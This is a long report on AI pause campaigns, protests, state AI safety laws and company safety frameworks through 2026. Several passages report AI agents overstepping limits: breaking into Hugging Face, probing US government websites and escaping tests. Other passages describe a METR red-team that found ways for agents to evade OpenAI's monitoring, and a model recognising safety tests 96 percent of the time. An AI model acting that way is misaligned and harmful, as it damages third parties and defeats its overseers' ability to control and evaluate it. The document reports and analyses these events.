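Other AI protests had different aims. On October 20 the new American group Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists and union leaders, held rallies across 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, some with signs about data centers using up water. Hundreds marched through London again on December 5. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, an organizer's invitation, asked for regulation and democratic oversight but did not mention a pause. Counting every AI protest as support for a pause would therefore exaggerate the movement's size.

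A broad coalition can still be useful. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the backing of PauseAI and ControlAI along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Few other causes have united these organizations. PauseAI's organizers say a member of the European Parliament told them in February that she agreed with them but needed to see more public support before she could act. They see their marches mainly as a way to show politicians how many voters care.

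Polls suggest that many more people worry about AI than march against it. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was 50 percent in mid-2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT just before the first survey, and the open letter came out between the first and the second, so the letter may have contributed to the rise. But concern changed little over the next two years, while PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI were campaigning.

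By September 2026, Team Human could cite a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, in which 68 percent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A single poll does not show a trend, and the campaign had reason to choose a favorable one. Support for a policy can also be shallow, as American support for the nuclear ban treaty was, and opponents can argue that a pause would mean losing to China.

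People's reasons for worrying about AI affect which laws would satisfy them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* notes that Americans are generally pessimistic because of nearer problems, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. Team Human's signers also have varied reasons. One creator cites AI models that broke out of a test and hacked a real company, another cites the environment, and a third cites misinformation. All three signed the same demand, but a new law on data centers might satisfy the second, and one on deepfakes might satisfy the third.

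### A bill to ban superintelligence

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill containing most of what the campaigners had asked for. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, list its main provisions:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
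- Companies must pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models.
- People who try to get around the ban or the pause face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.
- The United States will seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and export controls.

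The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most readers would expect "superintelligence" to mean more than matching people, and a developer could reasonably ask whether its current models already meet the definition. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Diplomats spent years working out what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Congress has barely begun the same debate about superintelligence.

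Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but some campaigners did not. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", although his organization had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. According to Casar, some people in the tech industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

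AP's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Sanders seems to have been thinking about the November elections as much as the votes in Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Democrats who may run for president in 2028 were already publishing plans for AI.

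However the Democrats fared in the elections, the largest obstacle is still President Trump, who opposes the idea and stays in office until January 2029. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill counts as attention on the ladder of outcomes, since no legislature has voted on a pause or a ban.

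The campaigners can still claim some influence over the bill's content. It combines the demands of PauseAI and the 2025 statement, which were to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence. When lawmakers wanted to do something dramatic about AI, they had a proposal the public had already heard of, much as diplomats have earlier wording to reuse. This is probably the clearest sign of the movement's influence on policy.

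### The pauses that did happen

No leading AI company had paused training before the summer of 2026. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News reported the pause on August 18 in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

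On September 25, OpenAI announced another halt, this time to the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

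These interruptions in production are more than the campaign against nuclear weapons has achieved, but they were not the pause that AI campaigners had asked for. Each company decided when to stop, which work to stop and when to start again, and no outside body could enforce its decision. Other work continued. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that on August 28, ten days after news of its first pause, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions by companies. No government has ordered any company to pause.

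The companies also changed how they monitor their models. OpenAI built a system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and triggers an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. These are technical responses to a security failure, and they would make sense even if there had been no protests.

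Investors showed no sign of shunning AI companies. In September Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but that was OpenAI's decision and not a result of investors refusing to buy shares.

### The incidents and the insiders

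The campaign against killer robots never had a photograph of a victim, but the pause movement got something close to one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed incidents of its own. In the cases OpenAI disclosed in September, its agents found developer keys on a Department of Education website and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Neither case seems to have exposed private data. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

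After the July incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if that became necessary. The number of signers later passed 1,300. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

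Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 7 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to consider whether they should keep their heads down. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that employees at AI companies tend to be more worried the more senior they are.

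Coxon's appeal uses shame on people with scarce skills, and weapons makers might lose their engineers in the same way. One resignation hardly slows a company down, and staff had left other laboratories with similar warnings before. The resignation mattered more as testimony, and in this case insiders supplied the campaigners' message. About ten days later protesters went to Downing Street to demand tougher controls, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) took its title from Hubinger's estimate.

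The insiders' worries also predate the pause groups. In 2022, the research project AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The campaigners and the companies' safety staff also come partly from the same circles. Elmore and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, both have a background in AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the safety research. The protests and the staff letters may therefore have a common cause, rather than one having led to the other.

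The companies' first pauses came straight after the security incidents. Some people in the industry credited the staff letter instead. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter, and added that next time companies should act before anything goes wrong. But the incidents had prompted the letter, so the two explanations overlap. No published account traces the companies' decisions to PauseAI or Stop AI. The most likely effect of three years of campaigning is that, when the incidents happened, reporters and politicians were already familiar with the term "pause" and executives knew that outsiders would ask them for one.

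### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair. Federal officials say he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document describing a plan to kill Altman. The document mentioned humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to list other chief executives.

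PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone said it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore was traveling to Washington at the time to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress, and she spent the trip answering questions about him.

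An earlier episode had weakened Stop AI's position. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner, one of the group's cofounders, was threatening to murder people there. He had allegedly just assaulted a colleague who tried to stop him from buying weapons. Stop AI itself warned the authorities and the AI companies. It says it removed both founders in 2025. Kirchner was still missing as of April 2026.

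Within two days of the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed the groups for years, granted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that people who keep saying extinction is imminent should expect some anxious young follower to act on it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping pause campaigners together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring peaceful critics was more likely to produce violence. Agustín Covarrubias, who runs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not think it fair to blame the safety community, though he said it needed to work actively against radicalization.

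If rhetoric about extinction is to blame for the attack, the people who build AI systems share the responsibility, because they use it too. In May 2023, Altman backed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he gave his estimate of more than 10 percent, five months after the attack. Altman said he sympathized with people who feel hostile to technology, and he asked everyone, not only the campaigners, to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

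The attack does not seem to have hurt the cause for long. Hundreds marched in San Francisco three months later, the creators' appeal attracted some of the largest channels on YouTube, and the September poll found two-thirds of voters in favor of a pause. Support may still have dipped in April, which a single poll in September could not show. The attack also brought no visible change in federal policy, either toward stricter rules for AI or against the groups. Goldman's article shows a smaller harm, as organizers had to use their time and credibility to explain who was not a member.

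### Did the campaign harden the opposition?

Critics often say that pause campaigners' apocalyptic language hardened opposition from industry and the White House. If so, that opposition should have grown as the campaign became louder.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The open letter asks for a six-month pause, and no company agrees |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office |
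| April 2026 | The attack on Altman's home, after which a White House adviser blames "doomers" |
| July and August 2026 | Agents break into outside systems, staff ask for a way to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
| September 12, 2026 | The leaders of four major AI developers endorse a slower pace |
| September 22 to 26, 2026 | Trump attacks a "globalist scheme to control" AI and says he will not be "putting on brakes" |

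The White House was hostile well before the campaign had much public support. Trump dropped the previous administration's safety rules when PauseAI was still holding small protests, and his stated reason, the race with China, has hardly changed. The firebombing gave his advisers a new accusation to make, but there is little sign that it changed their policy. In the same week that he refused to slow down, Trump also agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, which suggests that his government had not simply become more stubborn.

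Trump's response has something in common with Cuba's response to American condemnation, which Adler-Nissen called counter-stigmatization. Campaigners had spent a year trying to make superintelligence a frightening word. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he would use it as his name for AI, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and he promised that America would win the race to it. He treated the two things the campaigners most wanted to make shameful as sources of national pride.

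According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published a long essay on September 12 arguing that companies need to pace the development of their models, and by that evening Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed with him. Musk had signed the 2023 letter and founded his own AI company the same year. The four men took this position five months after the firebombing and five days after Coxon resigned. If the campaign had made their companies more resistant to slowing down, the effect did not last.

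ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. Other executives disliked the suggestion that they could not keep their products safe. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules to protect them from competitors, or were staging something for the elections. The first suspicion is plausible, because a large company can afford outside evaluators more easily than a small one.

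The executives also endorsed a milder policy than the campaigners wanted. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and described the Sanders proposal as the more extreme alternative. If that is right, the demand for a ban helped by making a slower pace look moderate, even to people who thought the ban absurd. But the executives had also been through a frightening summer, and their statements do not show which influenced them more.

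The companies are easier to hold to the principle now that they have endorsed it, much as Britain was easier to hold to account after it defended its bomblets as reliable. Sanders immediately told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. Sacks, from the opposite side, also tried to hold the companies to the principle, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Thirteen days later OpenAI halted the training of its latest models, but said the reason was what its agents had done on the government's websites.

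## What has technical engagement with AI developers and lawmakers achieved?

Since September 2025, people who worked with AI companies and lawmakers have helped to pass three laws, in California, New York and Illinois, that require the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious accidents. None of these laws limits how capable an AI system may be, and no legislature has voted on an AI pause.

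Outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities when companies give them access. Safety researchers inside the companies build safeguards and help write safety frameworks, public documents in which a company says which abilities it would consider dangerous and how it would respond. Academics and policy groups help legislators turn such practices into bills.

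### How a company policy became state law

The idea of a safety framework came from the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023. That September, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish such a framework, which it called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its if-then rules were loosely modeled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model showed certain abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would not release it or train a more powerful one until specific safeguards were in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

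California legislators took a less direct route to the same idea. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener got a stronger bill, SB 1047, through the legislature. It would have required developers to put safeguards in place for models that cost over $100 million to train, and to test whether those models could cause critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September and asked for an alternative from an expert working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener's office then changed a new bill, SB 53, to "more closely align" with its recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom signed it on September 29.

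The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that some disclosed too little. New York's legislators put nearly the same sentence into their *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders had used the Californian law as their template, according to JD Supra, and Illinois then modeled its own bill on the other two, according to Capitol News Illinois. In less than three years, a nonprofit's suggestion had become one company's policy and then law in three states.

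### What the laws require

All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes other ways the laws differ.

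| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
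| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 lets each company decide which abilities are dangerous. The official analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards. A company could, in principle, comply with a framework that lets it train and release almost anything, as long as it describes its approach truthfully and follows it. Since a company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise less.

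New York comes closest to requiring a license, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, so a company can file it without showing that its model is safe.

The reporting rule is also narrower than it sounds. Under the California and New York laws, theft of a model or loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception counts if the model uses it to undermine its developer's controls and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident may well have fallen outside the definition. According to the Assembly committee, legislators limited the definition to incidents that cause harm as one of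 several changes to satisfy the bill's opponents.

The laws still do more than voluntary policies can, because a company that stops reporting now breaks the law, even if its competitors have stopped too. Large developers in California must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only internally. The state keeps these confidential, but officials can learn about a dangerous model before the public can use it. This matters because the agents that caused trouble in 2026 did so during companies' own tests. It is too early to judge how well this works, since California's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until the start of 2027, and New York's a year later.

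### Modest bills and determined opponents

Advocates of technical engagement often expect modest, well-drafted proposals to meet less resistance, and California's experience partly supports them. SB 1047 was the top target of Silicon Valley lobbyists and made prominent politicians nervous, including Nancy Pelosi, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quoted a year later, he agreed that safety protocols "must be adopted" but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0, and Anthropic supported it.

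Its sponsors gave up a good deal to get there. During 2025 legislators made these changes, among others:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They removed whistleblower protection for contractors.
- They let companies keep risk assessments of internal models out of public view.

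Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, were still listed as opponents in September 2025, and three other business groups wanted more amendments. The committee cautioned that some of these groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers reportedly agreed to changes she wanted. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a company $1 million and a later one $3 million. For any company covered by the rules on frameworks, the fine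 for a first violation would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Some in the industry also opposed the bill's sponsor. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. The announcement came a month before Hochul signed the bill, so other legislators could already see that sponsoring even a disclosure law might draw industry-funded opposition to their campaigns.

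Opponents also tried to override the states through the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither attempt stopped the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. It is hard to blame the opposition on apocalyptic slogans, since these bills mainly required companies to describe what they were doing.

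Illinois has adopted an audit requirement that California dropped. Its law makes large developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, two years before California's requirement would have started. The bill had bipartisan support, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Companies may meet some of the state's requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard includes audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

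### The promise to pause

Anthropic's policy originally included a conditional promise to pause. In 2023 the company wrote that its rules "implicitly" required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up. At first it could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer racing toward a catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

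On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the new version, the company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection against theft by foreign governments into the second group. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

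Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its models now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. An if-then rule works only if evaluators can tell when its condition has been met, and for the most worrying abilities they could not.

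Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticized Anthropic, said the company was dropping its "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first, but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their frameworks.

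Williams and Freund write that the promise Anthropic withdrew had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Their description also fits a stigma campaign. But a company can escape this kind of pressure by withdrawing its promise, if it expects less trouble from doing so than from keeping it. California law did not prevent the withdrawal, because it requires a company to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days but does not forbid a weaker one. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, so its main policy is still voluntary. It revised that policy three more times by the end of May.

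On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which its cofounder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. They cited internal data, including that the company's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May. Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", Scientific American reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic expected to slow its own development if other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify.

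Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* pointed to the heavily hedged wording and the company's approaching stock market listing. Clark and Favaro conceded that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Unlike the 2023 promise, which had depended on one company's decision, this one depended on a verification system that did not exist. Anthropic paused some training that August, though no remaining promise required it to.

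### Access, and who controls it

Evaluators can find faults that protesters cannot. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers, one from the safety organization Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Technical engagement appears to have directly changed the company's conduct in this case.

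Pre-release testing depends on the company's consent, though. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. It found that Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a safety test in 96 percent of cases, so good behavior in the test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

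Working closely with companies can also blur the line between overseeing them and working for them. Matt Clifford, who helped organize Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, took a full-time job at Anthropic. He then said he would step down as chair of a government research agency after critics complained of possible conflicts of interest.

The risks for insiders became clearer on October 9, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's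 messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Both sides may be partly right, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing what an evaluator needs. The dismissals did not stop METR from publishing its findings on OpenAI's monitoring thirteen days later, but they may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. Whistleblower laws offer limited help. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

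### The White House accord

Technical engagement also produced voluntary commitments at the federal level. On September 29, 2026, days after Trump had refused to slow AI down, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

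The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The accord does not limit what the companies may build, and a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, whereas in Illinois it would face a fine. But the accord's audits could start a year before those in Illinois, and they have the backing of an administration that had tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. The accord came after the summer's break-ins, the staff letter and the Sanders bill, so it is hard to credit it to patient advice alone.

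### Did outside pressure help the insiders?

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office released on the day of the 2024 veto, quotes him as saying that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He also said the debate had forced the major AI companies "to get specific" about the protections they could offer, and he credited a coalition that included Hollywood, women's groups and young activists. He had reason to look for consolation after losing, but events partly bore him out a year later, when a leading company supported his next bill.

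A year later, Wiener described the achievement differently. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by his office, presents SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments" and enacts the experts' advice. When Newsom signed it, Wiener thanked him for convening the working group, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The law's findings cite the experts' report, hearing testimony and the companies' own practices, and do not mention protests. Legislators have good reason to prefer such sources, since a law based on expert advice is easier to defend than one that gives in to demonstrators.

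But Newsom commissioned the experts only because the legislature had sent him a stronger bill and he needed an alternative to signing it. Public pressure gave specialists an opportunity, and they decided how to use it. In much the same way, the outcry over landmines led to the conference that banned blinding lasers.

The organizations overlapped as well. Two advocacy groups, Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the later statement condemning Anthropic, also sponsored SB 1047. None of the sponsors was a pause group, and no lawmaker involved in the three state laws is on record crediting the street protests.

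Some politicians combine moral blame with technical rules. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which is mostly about paperwork and audits, he said many members of Congress were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, and accused a handful of companies of trying to evade accountability.

In Britain, the pressure came from people who had spent years working on the technology. After Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings from his Anthropic colleagues, the politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence, which goes further than any of the state laws. He wrote that opinions ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to suspicions of "marketing hype" before companies went public, and that governments had to step in either way.

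## When have companies given way to moral pressure?

Campaigners can try to shame a company through the people it depends on, whether customers, lenders, employees or the officials who license its sales. European supermarkets took genetically modified ingredients out of their food, Google gave up a Pentagon contract, and the last American maker of cluster bombs stopped making them. Google later took on Pentagon work again, while the other two changes have mostly lasted.

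### The last American maker of cluster bombs

Textron, a conglomerate best known for Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, also made a cluster bomb called the sensor-fuzed weapon, which released 40 small warheads that searched for vehicles. Textron said fewer than 1 percent of the warheads failed, which kept the bomb within the limit Congress had set for exports. After the Saudi-led coalition began using it in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch reported finding warheads that had not exploded. In August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making the bomb.

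Some investors had avoided Textron for years while it kept making its cluster bomb. Norway's government pension fund, one of the largest investors in the world, excluded the company at the start of 2009, soon after governments signed the cluster munition treaty. The Dutch peace organization PAX regularly published the names of banks and funds that still invested in Textron.

The export problem was newer. The US Air Force had stopped ordering the weapon, so Textron depended on foreign sales, which needed approval from the administration and Congress. In May 2016 the White House blocked the transfer to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House of Representatives came within a dozen votes of banning such transfers. In August Textron told investors that the political climate had made approvals hard to get.

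This explanation isn't conclusive, because a company would rather blame politicians than admit that its shareholders were embarrassed. But seven years of exclusion had not ended production, and Textron stopped about three months after the White House intervened. The exclusions may have made the decision easier, since closing one small product line removed a problem for the whole group. Campaigners also deserve some credit for the blocked exports, because officials and members of Congress were reacting partly to evidence that campaigners had gathered in Yemen. Their shaming seems to have affected Textron mainly through the government that licensed its sales. Textron has had little reason to restart production because it has no American orders to fill.

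### What happens when funds refuse

Selling a company's shares takes no money away from it, because another investor buys them. The company suffers only if it needs new capital and so many investors or banks refuse to provide it that raising it becomes expensive. Weapons makers with long government contracts often don't need new capital.

Exclusion puts more pressure on a company that also sells other products. Hanwha, a South Korean group, made cluster munitions and also sold solar panels in Europe, where investors and customers objected to the weapons. In 2020 it moved the cluster munitions business into a separate company. Hanwha's reputation improved, but the weapons stayed in production under another owner.

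A drop in total investment can also overstate how much money investors withdrew. PAX counted 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in cluster munition makers in 2017, and 88 institutions with $9 billion a year later. Much of the drop occurred because two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, were no longer on the list of makers, so PAX stopped counting the money invested in them, whether or not the investors had sold their holdings.

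Fewer financial institutions now invest in nuclear weapons makers, but the remaining investments are worth more. The Dutch pension fund ABP decided to sell its holdings in these companies in January 2018, six months after governments adopted the nuclear ban treaty, and other funds made similar decisions. PAX and ICAN counted 338 institutions investing in nuclear weapons makers in their 2021 report and 260 in early 2025. But the remaining investors' shares and bonds had risen in value to more than $500 billion as governments ordered more weapons.

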